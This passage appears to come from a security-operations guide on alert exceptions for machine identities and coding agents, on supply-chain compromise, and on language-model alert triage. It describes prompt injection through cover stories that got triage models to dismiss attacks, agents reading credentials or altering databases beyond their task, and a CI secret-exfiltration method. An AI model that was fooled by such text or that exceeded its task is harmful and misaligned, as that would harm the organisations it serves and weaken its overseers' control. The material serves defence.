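An exception can suppress an alert, downgrade it to a queue that analysts read when they have time, or keep its priority and label it with the likely explanation. Suppression saves the most work but also hides the most, though the team can still store and count the suppressed alerts. If an exception that normally suppresses one alert a night suddenly suppresses 12, someone should find out why.

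For a rule with a count threshold, the team also has to decide whether the exception applies to single events or to the alert as a whole. Suppose the breadth rule fires at 30 hosts, and an attacker uses the tool's account during a normal run to reach 20 servers that aren't on the approved list. An exception that suppresses every alert on the account hides this. So does one that drops logins to approved servers before counting, because only 20 hosts remain. The SOC gets an alert only if the exception requires every host in the alert to be on the approved list. That exception also lets through a false positive each time engineers add a server and forget to update the list.

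### What exceptions gained and lost in a simulation

Canale measured how simple exceptions affected the correlation rules in his simulated company. Each exception covered one rule and one person, machine or service. If a rule fired on an entity's harmless activity during the 12-hour learning period, he suppressed that rule for that entity afterwards. He also fed the remaining signals into rarity-weighted fusion.

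| Method | False positives a day | Attacks found using all alerts | Attacks found within ten a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation rules | 4,310 | 69% | 0% |
| Correlation rules with exceptions | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Rarity-weighted fusion | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Rarity-weighted fusion with exceptions | 11 | 63% | 63% |

The exceptions removed 98.6% of the rules' false positives and hid about one in eight of the attacks that the rules had found. This is an excellent tradeoff for a SOC that can investigate only ten false positives a day, because it would have found no attacks without the exceptions. The 52% is somewhat high, since it fell by eight percentage points when Canale fixed the threshold beforehand and treated alerts with equal scores as a group.

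Fusion lost no recall, probably because it gives more weight to rules that fire less often. If exceptions cut the hypothetical breadth rule's alerts from 400 a day to 15, the weight of each remaining signal rises from 0.02 to 0.32.

A real team should expect exceptions to hide more attacks than they did in Canale's simulation. Canale knew which activity was harmless because the simulation labels every attack, while a real team might exempt the activity of an intruder who is already inside. His simulated attacks also didn't target exempted accounts. If exceptions hid one in eight detectable intrusions at the example company, the breadth rule's recall would fall from 90% to 79%, and the number of false alerts per intrusion found would fall from about 44,000 to 1,900. But intruders look for accounts with wide permissions, and these often belong to the automation that a SOC exempts. If half of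 all intrusions came through the 18 exempted identities, recall would be 45%.

Canale finalized the rules and exceptions using 16 attack types, then wrote ten more types to test them on. With the exceptions in place, the rules detected 85% of attacks from the original types and 22% from the new ones.

The rules were also designed without the later attacks, so this 63-point gap is not evidence against exceptions. Canale doesn't report the same split for rules without exceptions, but his overall figures limit how much the exceptions could have contributed. The exceptions lowered recall by nine points across all 26 attack types. If all 26 were equally common and the entire loss fell on the ten later types, recall on those ten would have dropped by 9 × 26 ÷ 10, or about 23 points. The other 40 points would still have to come from rules that didn't cover the new attacks.

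### Which keys an intruder can forge or borrow

An exception's key is the detail it checks to recognize the actor. An intruder can forge a key by imitating it, or borrow it by acting through something that has it. The table starts with the weakest key.

| Key | How an intruder forges it | How an intruder borrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared user agent (the name a program gives in a web request) | Put the name in the request | No need |
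| Process name | Rename a program | Start the real program |
| File path | Copy a program into the folder, if its permissions allow this | Run the program that is already there |
| Address range | Difficult, because replies go to the real address | Work from a machine inside the range |
| Code signature | Requires the publisher's signing key | Run the signed program with harmful instructions |
| Short-lived workload identity tied to one run | Requires the platform's signing key | Take over that run, or copy its credential before it expires |

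The order is approximate. A path that only administrators can write to is stronger than a public cloud's address range, where anyone can rent a machine. A signature proves who published a program but not who is using it. The certutil tool that Codex used to request the Python installer has a valid Microsoft signature even when an attacker runs it.

Harrell (2026), a marketing director at Cequence, which sells bot defenses, lists IP addresses with user agents among the details that attackers change freely. This is a good argument against blocking intruders by address, because they can switch to any address that isn't blocked, as the Sysdig intruder did with every request. Matching an allowlist is harder, because the intruder needs one of a few particular addresses.

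### AI agents under false names

Trusting a declared name fails even against unsophisticated attackers. During one week in October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits that used the name of a popular consumer AI agent, according to Cequence figures reported by Pogorelec (2026) in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*. The visits were credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. They averaged 41 a minute and totaled about 1.5 times the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

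These visits all went to the sign-in page and returned errors. An exception for the agent's name would have hidden them all, but limiting it to product pages would have kept them visible. That limit would cause some false positives, because genuine agents sign in too. In a separate sample of 281,627 agent visits, about one in seven went beyond reading and comparing products to actions such as buying, signing in or managing an account. Cequence recommends judging the session by what it does, and a client that visits only the sign-in page and fails every time is abusive whatever name it uses.

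Attackers can also try many names. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes one actor that posed as 32 AI bots while looking for credentials. *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the names included the crawlers OpenAI and Anthropic use to collect web pages, and that the scanner searched for private keys and cloud configuration files. The actor needs a website to have exempted only one of these names.

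*AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions that the security company Arkose Labs saw between July and September 2026 included no verified identity. An exception that required a verified identity would therefore have covered only 2.3% of the legitimate sessions.

At a telecom carrier, a personal agent presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser. Within three weeks, its traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. A browser update exposed it, because nearly all of its traffic moved to the new version in about 48 hours, while the carrier's customers took about two weeks. Pogorelec reports that the carrier let the traffic continue under monitoring, which is similar to labeling an alert instead of suppressing it.

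### Identities that last for one run

Inside its own network, a company can issue stronger keys than a declared name. A workload identity is a credential that a platform gives to a program so that other systems can recognize it. For a build pipeline, a short-lived version can work as follows:

1. The pipeline platform starts a job and gives it a signed token that names the code repository, the branch and the run, and includes an expiry time.
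2. The job sends the token to the cloud provider.
3. The provider checks the signature and any conditions that the company has set, such as a particular repository and its main branch.
4. The provider returns temporary credentials for the pipeline's role.

An exception can then cover a particular repository, branch and run instead of every use of the role. Suppose the pipeline runs 20 times a day for six minutes each time. With an exception for a permanent key, a thief can avoid the alert 24 hours a day. If the exception applies only during runs, that falls to two hours. If it also requires the identity of the current run, the thief needs a new token every few minutes.

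The run number should come from the signed token and not from the session name, which the program requesting the session usually chooses.

Some automation, such as software robots that sign in to old applications with a password, can't use these identities. For these, the team has to compensate by narrowing the other parts of the exception, especially the targets and permitted actions.

### Narrowing an exception for coding agents

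Suppose a SOC receives too many alerts like those on Codex's attempts to download Python, so an analyst suppresses all alerts on processes started by claude.exe, codex.exe or cursor.exe. This exception specifies an actor (the parent process) and a treatment (suppression), but no rule, action, target, time, expiry or owner.

The team could narrow the exception in two steps. The intermediate version keeps the process names but covers only the rules for downloads with certutil and bitsadmin. The narrow version adds these conditions:

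- The agent is a genuine copy of Codex, which the team checks by its signature or file hash, on a developer's machine.
- The download address has the exact host name www.python.org.
- The alert moves to a low-priority queue instead of disappearing.
- The entry expires after 30 days, by which time the developer tools team, its owner, will have given agents an approved way to install Python.

The exact host name matters. A condition that looked for the text "python.org" anywhere in the address would also accept a server called python.org.attacker.example.

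The table applies the three versions to activity that Sophos observed and to two invented attacks. The endpoint software still blocks the downloads in every case, because the exception changes only the alerts.

| Activity | Broad version | Intermediate version | Narrow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex requests Python from python.org | No alert | No alert | Low-priority alert |
| A malicious package makes Codex request a program from an attacker's server | No alert | No alert | Alert |
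| Malware renamed codex.exe makes the same request | No alert | No alert | Alert |
| Claude Code lists the entries in Windows Credential Manager | No alert | Alert | Alert |
| Claude Code's script reads the browser's stored credentials | No alert | Alert | Alert |
| Cursor puts a script in the Windows startup folder | No alert | Alert | Alert |

In the Cursor case, the coding agent used PowerShell to write a script that would run each time the user logged in. The file name referred to an application called EZConvert, but Sophos could not confirm the script's purpose without its contents. Sophos's software blocked the script, and the company says it wouldn't expect this behavior from a coding agent. With the broad exception, nobody would have asked the developer about it.

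Even the narrow exception gives an intruder a small advantage. An intruder who controls Codex could try to download the genuine Python installer to run an attack script with it later, and the first alert would go to the low-priority queue. All other rules would still apply to the script.

Narrow exceptions also take more work. If agents download installers from 25 publishers, the team has to maintain 25 addresses, and an agent that tries a new address will trigger an alert. An approved installation method would save the team more work than 25 exceptions.

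### A trusted build step turns malicious

Precise keys cannot help when an attacker changes the trusted automation itself. In March 2025, attackers did this to tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub action (a reusable build step) that lists the files a developer has changed. More than 23,000 code repositories used it, according to *Harden-Runner detection* (Sharma, 2025). None of the published accounts discussed here attributes the attack to an AI agent, but an AI-driven intruder could do the same.

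The attackers used a stolen token to add malicious code to the action under the name of renovate[bot], a program that updates software dependencies. Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* explains that this change became part of a request from the real bot, which the repository was set to accept automatically. An exception for the bot's changes would have hidden the forged change.

The attackers then redirected the action's version tags, which pipelines use to request a particular release. Esler (2025) reported in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* that they pointed all 361 tags to a malicious change dated 16:57 UTC on 14 March. Pipelines that had used the same version for years now ran the attackers' code.

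On Linux machines, the code downloaded a Python script from GitHub's text-sharing service, gist.githubusercontent.com. The script ran with administrator rights and read the memory of Runner.Worker, the process that runs a pipeline job. The malicious code extracted the job's secrets, encoded them twice and printed them in the build log, which anyone could read if the repository was public. The exposed secrets included access keys, tokens for GitHub and the npm package registry, and private encryption keys, according to CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025).

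StepSecurity, where Sharma works, discovered the attack because its monitoring software flagged the unexpected connection to the snippet service. The table shows how various exceptions would have affected a company that used the action.

| Exception | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| All activity on build machines | Hides everything |
| The action's name | Hides everything the action does |
| The action's name and version tag | Hides everything, because the tag now points to the malicious code |
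| Downloads from any address ending in githubusercontent.com | Hides the connection that exposed the attack |
| Downloads only from hosts that this job normally uses | Leaves the alert on the snippet service |
| The action's name and the exact hash of its code | Does not apply to the malicious code |
| The pipeline's role, for the breadth rule only | Leaves alerts from all other rules |

The hash is a fingerprint of a particular version, so it changes when the code does. Sharma recommends requesting actions by their full hash, and pipelines that already did so generally continued to run the old code. This protection has two gaps. Many companies use a bot to update the hashes, and a bot that did so automatically during the about 21 hours between the malicious version's release and GitHub's removal of the action would have approved the attackers' code. An action can also load other actions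 by tag. The tj-actions attackers got their token this way, because one of the project's actions loaded another that they had already compromised.

A short-lived workload identity would not have exposed the attack either. The malicious code ran inside a real job, on the right machine, with a valid token and a matching run record. Temporary credentials would still have reduced the damage, because a key that expires within an hour is much less useful to someone who finds it in a log the next day.

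Legitimate automation and an attacker that behaves like it still differ in identity. Here the attacker also had the pipeline's identity, and most of its behavior was normal. The remaining evidence was what the action did and whether anybody had authorized it. A step that lists changed files has no reason to read another program's memory, and nobody at the affected companies had approved the new code.

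Even that evidence can be limited. If the attackers had included the Python script in the action instead of downloading it, the pipeline would not have contacted an unexpected host. They exposed the secrets in the build log, which every job writes to, so the memory read would have been the main clue. Evidence about authorization can also be missing, since Unit 42 notes that GitHub's audit log doesn't record tag changes for organizations on its free plan. Unit 42 traced the campaign's start to November 2024, about four months before StepSecurity discovered the compromised action.

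### Reviewing exceptions

Expiry dates force the team to review each exception, but they should be staggered. If all 18 exceptions in the example expired on the same day, 385 daily alerts would return at once, and a tired analyst would probably renew every exception. Spreading the 18 reviews over 90 days means one every five days. At each review, the owner should confirm that the program still exists, still needs the exception and still has the same targets. A major change to the program should trigger an earlier review.

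Exceptions that no longer match any activity are the easiest to remove. They save no work but could still hide an intruder who finds the old account. The team should check with the owner before removing one, because a job that runs once a year can look abandoned for months.

The team should also replay past attacks against the exceptions. It keeps the logs from real intrusions and staged attacks, runs the rules on them with and without exceptions, and lists the attacks that no longer raise any alert. Suppose the rules detect 30 of 40 recorded attacks without exceptions and 26 with them. The team then removes one exception at a time:

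| Exception removed | False positives that return each day | Attacks detected again |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment tool, all rules | 180 | 2 |
| Vulnerability scanner, breadth rule | 60 | 0 |
| Retired backup account, all rules | 0 | 1 |

The team can delete the exception for the backup account and keep the one for the scanner. It should limit the deployment tool's exception to the breadth rule, then repeat the test. The fourth hidden attack doesn't appear in the table because two exceptions cover it, so removing only one of them doesn't restore the alert.

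The comparison has to list individual attacks, because a total can hide a serious loss. Canale suggests using simulated attacks as a nightly regression test. In his trial, every headline measure for a newly simulated period stayed within three standard deviations of its usual value. His confidence interval for the correlation rules implies that their recall had a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points between periods, so a test with a limit of three standard deviations would miss any drop smaller than 10.5 points. An exception that hid every case of one of 26 attack types would lower recall by less than four points if the types were equally common, and would usually pass.

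Replays can include only attacks that somebody has recorded or thought of. Canale's results on later attack types are a good reason to add new attacks regularly, preferably ones written by someone who didn't design the rules or exceptions.

Some alerts should never be suppressible, even for the most trusted automation. A reasonable list would include:

- reading the memory of the process that runs a pipeline job
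- decrypting passwords saved in a browser
- creating an administrator, or an access key for another account
- turning off logging or security software
- changing the exceptions themselves.

The last item matters because an intruder who can edit the exceptions can switch off any other alert. A second person should approve each change, and the team should restrict who can read the list, since an intruder could use it to choose which accounts to steal.

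Legitimate automation occasionally does things on this list. A scheduled job that replaces old access keys might create 60 new ones on the first of the month. The SOC can merge the resulting alerts into one, label it with the job's run number and compare the new keys with the list of accounts whose keys were due for replacement. The alert will then show any extra key the job creates.

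## Investigating an alert on an automated identity

Even with good baselines and narrow exceptions, some alerts on machine identities reach an analyst. A typical alert contains a count, such as 26 reads of secrets in four minutes, and the name of an account that an intruder could have stolen. The analyst has to find out whether somebody authorized the work, whether the identity did only that work, and whether anyone else used its credential.

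### Five questions, in order

1. Which identity acted? The analyst traces a temporary session back to its role, and then to a particular pipeline run, software robot or agent session.
2. Did an authorized job, prompt or ticket exist at that moment? The approval should be older than the first action, and the job should still have been running at the last one.
3. Do the actions match the job's definition? The analyst compares the targets and operations in the log with those the job lists.
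4. Did any action serve no purpose of the job? A definition may let a release job read every secret in a folder, but releasing one service requires only that service's secrets.
5. Did anyone use the credential from elsewhere? The analyst searches for every use of it, from any address or client program, before, during and after the job.

Investigators need to search for other uses of the token even when the earlier answers show nothing suspicious, because a thief can use it while the real job is running. The search should also cover any keys the identity created and any roles it assumed. The intruder in the Sysdig case acted through 19 principals, so a search for the first stolen key would have covered only one of them.

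Evidence of authorization has to come from a record that the identity can't write, such as the pipeline's history or the ticketing system. A ticket number in a command line doesn't prove authorization, because the identity could have written it. In *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, Antipov (2026) gives the example of a new service that appears on ten servers at once. If administrators install software first and report it later, an AI investigator has no ticket to check the service against. It will either keep interrupting people or one day mistake an attack for routine work.

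Missing records should lead to a verdict of "unknown". *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested language-model investigators on 1,247 alerts, including 225 attacks. With each of five existing approaches, 97 to 208 of the attack investigations included at least one search that found nothing. Investigations that retrieved no records at all often dismissed the attack. With AIDA, a stricter protocol, every attack investigation retrieved some records before the decision, and AIDA escalated 23 of the 26 attacks that all five approaches had missed. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) likewise accepts more uncertain verdicts in exchange for fewer wrong ones. But each uncertain verdict takes an analyst's time, so a SOC that often lacks records will save little work.

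### One burst of cloud activity, three endings

Suppose a company lets a coding agent run its releases through a build pipeline. At 02:14, Elastic's rule for rapid secret retrieval fires on the pipeline's role, which has read 26 secrets and updated 25 services in four minutes. The pipeline's history shows an approved release, run 812, at that time. The release accounts for 25 of the reads, one for each service it updated, but the analyst still has to explain the 26th.

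| Question | Deployment | Agent exceeding its task | Stolen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which identity acted? | The release role, in run 812 | The release role, in run 812 | The release role, with run 812's token |
| Was there an authorized job? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not for the thief |
| Do the actions match its definition? | Yes, one service needs two secrets | No, the 26th secret is the billing database's administrator password | No, for the same reason |
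| Did an action serve no purpose of the job? | No | Yes, the agent used the password to change database settings | Yes, no step of the release needs the password |
| Did anyone use the credential from elsewhere? | No | No | Yes, from a rented server at 02:12 |
| Result | Benign positive | Exposure to fix | Intrusion |

An analyst who stops after finding run 812 would close all three cases as harmless. OpenAI's responders made a similar mistake on 27 June 2026, when they traced a port sweep to an authorized evaluation.

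The last two cases look different in the cloud log only because the thief used another server. If the thief had worked from the pipeline's own machine, the log would show the same role, address and token in both cases. The analyst would then need a record of what the agent did to tell them apart.

### What an agent's session log adds

A session log records what a user asked an AI agent to do and how the agent responded. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects and examines these logs at Uber. The system covers more than 7,200 computers and processes over 10,000 agent sessions a day.

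A program on each laptop reads the files that the coding agents Cursor, Claude Code and Cline store there. It links the user's prompt to the agent's written reasoning, and then to each tool call with its inputs and results. The tools connect through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between AI agents and other software.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a Jira ticket, and the agent reads the keys used to log in to servers and sends a web request. Summarizing a ticket gives the agent no reason to do either, but EDR software would record the file access and the connection without recording what the user asked for.

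In the release example, the session log could point to three different explanations for the 26th secret:

- The agent fetched the password after a database connection failed, so it exceeded its task.
- The agent fetched it after reading an instruction hidden in a downloaded package, so an attacker was directing the agent.
- The log contains no request for the password, so somebody else may have used the token.

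ADR first screens each session with a fast language model. A second model examines suspicious sessions more closely and can look up the tool's source code, known attack methods and company policies. Li and colleagues tested ADR on 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious. It detected 28 of the attacks (67%) and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. The best of three other detectors found 17 attacks and wrongly flagged 34 harmless tasks.

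The first screening missed some attacks. When the researchers sent every task straight to the second model, recall rose to about 80%, with two false positives. ADR also found only one of five attacks involving permission abuse, the category closest to an agent exceeding its task.

With zero false alarms in 260 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate still extends to 1.4%, which would mean 140 false alerts a day at 10,000 sessions a day. In production, Uber's analysts classed 34% of the alerts sent to them as true positives, 49% as false positives, and 17% as benign positives, which came mainly from the company's own security tests. The most common true positives were exposed credentials, so the share of alerts that revealed an intrusion was probably far below 34%.

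ADR collects its logs once an hour, while attackers take 29 minutes on average to spread from their first foothold. The logs are therefore better for explaining an alert than for stopping an attack. Li and colleagues found that exposed credentials had often left the company by the time ADR reported them. Uber added a check that scans each prompt for credentials before the agent sends it. Of the 212 credentials this check flagged, 206 were real.

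Like Ansible's job logs, the session files need a copy elsewhere, preferably made as the agent works and not an hour later.

### Language models that close alerts

A language model can investigate an alert before an analyst sees it. Canale tested this in his simulated company by giving a model every alert from rarity-weighted fusion, along with up to 25 of the events behind each alert and facts such as the person's role, usual hours and on-call status. The system closed any alert that the model labelled "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7.

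The test covered a day and a half and included 73 attacks, 39 of which fusion had detected. The table shows how many of those 39 had no alert left afterwards.

| Triage | False positives a day | Detected attacks left with no alert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small model | 2.7 | 17 (44%) |
| Flash-lite with limits on what it may close | 7.3 | 11 (28%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 (31%) |
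| Gemini 4 with tools to search for more evidence | 9.3 | 9 (23%) |

Without limits or search tools, both models removed about 90% of the false positives. A SOC that measured only false-positive reduction would consider them a success. Without facts about people and services, flash-lite's recall across all 73 attacks fell from 30% to 21%.

The agent in *SIR-Bench* (2026) was more cautious. It missed only 14 of 475 true incidents but failed to dismiss 85 of 319 false positives. At that rate, the breadth rule's 400 false alerts a day would still leave about 107 for analysts, more than ten times the example SOC's budget. The two studies show how much the result depends on how readily the model closes an alert, but they don't show which model is better, because they used different attacks and counted them differently.

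### Cover stories

Attackers can influence the triage model through text they control, such as the name of a program or the reason given for emergency access. Canale used a second model to write such text and try again whenever the triage model did not close the case. Direct instructions such as "classify as benign" had rarely worked in an earlier test. Cover stories worked better. One program's name included a ticket number and described a debugging session "authorized by the SRE team" for a production hotfix. An SRE (site reliability engineering) team keeps services running.

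Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attack cases without any added text. Cover stories led it to close 22% of the remaining cases on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed four of 28 cases without added text. Cover stories led it to close 17% of the remaining cases on the first attempt, and no more were closed within four attempts.

Canale had told the models to treat every field as untrusted data and never as an instruction. That doesn't protect against a false explanation, which contains no instruction. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found a related weakness in language models that look for vulnerabilities in code. The models checked an analysis tool's alarms but tended to trust the tool when it reported that code was safe.

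The investigator can detect an invented ticket number by looking it up. But the intruder may have copied a real number, so the investigator also has to check whether the ticket's contents match the identity's actions.

### A fixed policy on what the model may close

Canale then built a complete pipeline in which fixed rules limit which alerts the model can close. Rare, severe signals go straight to analysts, as does any alert with a risk of 0.9 or more. The model may close any other alert only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9. He tested this with Gemini 4 on three simulated two-day periods, and later on three new ones.

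| Result | First three periods | Three new periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected before triage | 127 | 128 |
| Attacks whose outcome depended on the model | 25 | 23 |
| Of these, attacks left with no alert | 0 | 4 |
| False positives a day after triage | 5.8 | 5.8 |

In the first three periods, the model reduced false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and missed none of the 25 attacks it classified. But a model that misses 10% of the attacks it classifies would still have a 7% chance of missing none of 25. Across all six periods, this model missed four of 48, or about 8%.

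Much of the improvement came from better alerts rather than from the limits on the model. In one period, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks when it received alerts from ordinary rarity-weighted fusion. It kept 67% in a pipeline that used exceptions and passed part of each signal's risk to linked people, machines and services. Both setups produced 3.3 false positives a day. In the second pipeline, one attack often raised several alerts. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained attack activity in the first three periods, but every attack involved still had another alert open. The limits kept four more attacks and added 2.5 false positives a day.

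The pipeline found only 14 of the 81 attacks whose types Canale had kept out of the tuning. The rules it relies on also did badly on those types.

### Hugging Face's experience

The system that first flagged the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face uses language models for triage. This one success does not contradict Canale's finding that such models also dismiss attacks, because there is no count of the attacks or false positives the system has handled.

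Alerts also need a prompt response. The intruder moved through several internal clusters over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that the company took too long to get a person involved, although Hugging Face doesn't say how long it took to respond to the first signals.

Hugging Face later used AI agents to analyze the intruder's recorded actions and separate real damage from decoys, which took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models had refused to help because the logs contained real attack commands, so the company ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The company advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident.

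Canale's results are a good reason to do that testing. When he replaced Gemini 4 with a small local model, it lost 15 of the 25 attacks it decided. All its training examples had a confidence of 0.9, so it output 0.9 every time and always met the policy's requirement. A version with twice as much training lost none of the 25, but it left 10.2 false positives a day instead of 5.8.

### How a "benign" verdict affects analysts

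Even when a person makes the final decision, the AI's verdict can influence it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. In one experiment, 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Overturning a "benign" verdict usually takes more work than accepting it, because the analyst has to investigate an alert they could otherwise close with a click.

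*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured the effect on 167 professional security analysts. Each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. Another saw the verdicts, explanations and approximate accuracy of Microsoft's triage agent. The experiment falsely labeled one of the malicious emails as non-malicious and one of the harmless emails as malicious.

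| Email | Analysts wrong without AI | Analysts wrong after seeing the false verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, labeled non-malicious | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless, labeled malicious | 48% | 54% |

The false reassurance nearly tripled the share of missed attacks, while the false alarm made no statistically significant difference. Each analyst saw only one email of each kind, so the percentages are based on about 50 judgments per group. The order of the emails may also have contributed to the increase in missed attacks, because analysts with AI always saw the falsely reassuring verdict after all the emails labeled malicious, while the other group saw the emails in random order.

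Bono concludes that analysts should review only the emails the agent considers malicious, since they mostly agree with its other verdicts. This saves a lot of time, but it means closing the other alerts automatically. If the agent wrongly clears 100 attacks, automatic closing would miss all of them, while the trial's rates imply that analysts who saw the verdict would miss 46 and analysts without AI would miss 17. Automatic closing may be reasonable for reported emails, most of which are harmless, but it is much harder to justify for a machine identity with administrator rights.

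A SOC could instead hide the verdict on a random sample of alerts until the analyst has reached an independent conclusion. Real intrusions are rare, so the sample should include staged attacks.

Counting disagreements between an AI assistant and an analyst misses cases where the analyst accepts a wrong "benign" verdict, because the two then agree. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied an assistant in a working SOC and found seven tickets on which the assistant and the analyst reached opposite verdicts. In all seven, the assistant chose "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one was a clear error by the assistant.

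### What a wrong response costs

The analyst often has to act before answering all five questions. The options differ in how much they disrupt legitimate work and how much they restrict an intruder.

| Response | Cost if the alert is false | What an intruder can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Only watch | Analyst time | Everything |
| Limit the identity's rights | Steps that need the removed rights fail | Use the remaining rights |
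| Revoke one token | One job fails and has to run again | Use other keys or secrets already taken |
| Block the pipeline | All releases stop, including urgent security fixes | Use a token already copied from the pipeline |

A simple calculation shows when a response is worthwhile. Let p be the probability of an intrusion, H the damage that acting now would prevent, and C the cost of acting by mistake. Acting is better than waiting if:

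p > C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose immediate action would prevent $200,000 of damage, wrongly revoking a token costs $200, and wrongly blocking the pipeline costs $20,000. The team should revoke the token if the probability of an intrusion is above 0.1%, but block the pipeline only if it is above 9%.

With ten false positives a day, an alert from the example breadth rule has a precision of 0.09%, so neither response is quite worthwhile on the alert alone. Suppose the analyst then finds that somebody used the token from an unknown address, which is 100 times as likely in an intrusion as in a false alarm. The probability of an intrusion rises to about 8%, which easily justifies revoking the token but not blocking the pipeline.

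In the release example, the deployment needs no response. For the agent that exceeded its task, the company should replace the database password and remove the role's access to it. In the stolen token example, it should revoke the token and replace all 26 secrets, because whoever took the token from the pipeline may have taken the others too. Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew were affected, then began replacing others as a precaution. Blocking the pipeline makes sense when the pipeline is malicious, as with the compromised tj-actions step, because every new run would expose more secrets.

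Canale also simulated automatic containment. If the model classified an alert as malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8, the system immediately isolated the person, machine or service. It closed alerts the model classified as benign and sent the rest for human review.

| Policy | Attacks contained | Median time | Human reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every alert | 32 | 28.7 minutes | 76 |
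| Automatic containment | 17 | 8.9 minutes | 6 |

Automatic containment was three times as fast but stopped about half as many attacks. Two of its 16 actions a day hit legitimate activity, such as an engineer working on an outage. Requiring a confidence of 0.95 reduced this only to 1.3 of 14 a day. Canale recommends automatic action only for a narrow set of cases in which the model is confident and a mistake would do little harm. That would allow revoking the token of a job that can run again, but not isolating an engineer during an outage.

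For more disruptive responses, a SOC can page a person, as Hugging Face now does for severe signals. Pages need a much tighter limit than ordinary alerts. If the example SOC paged someone for each of its ten daily false positives, about three pages would arrive between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., assuming an even spread over the day. The SOC should reserve pages for severe acts, such as the creation of an unexpected administrator, and give the person on call the authority to revoke credentials without waiting for the pipeline's owner.
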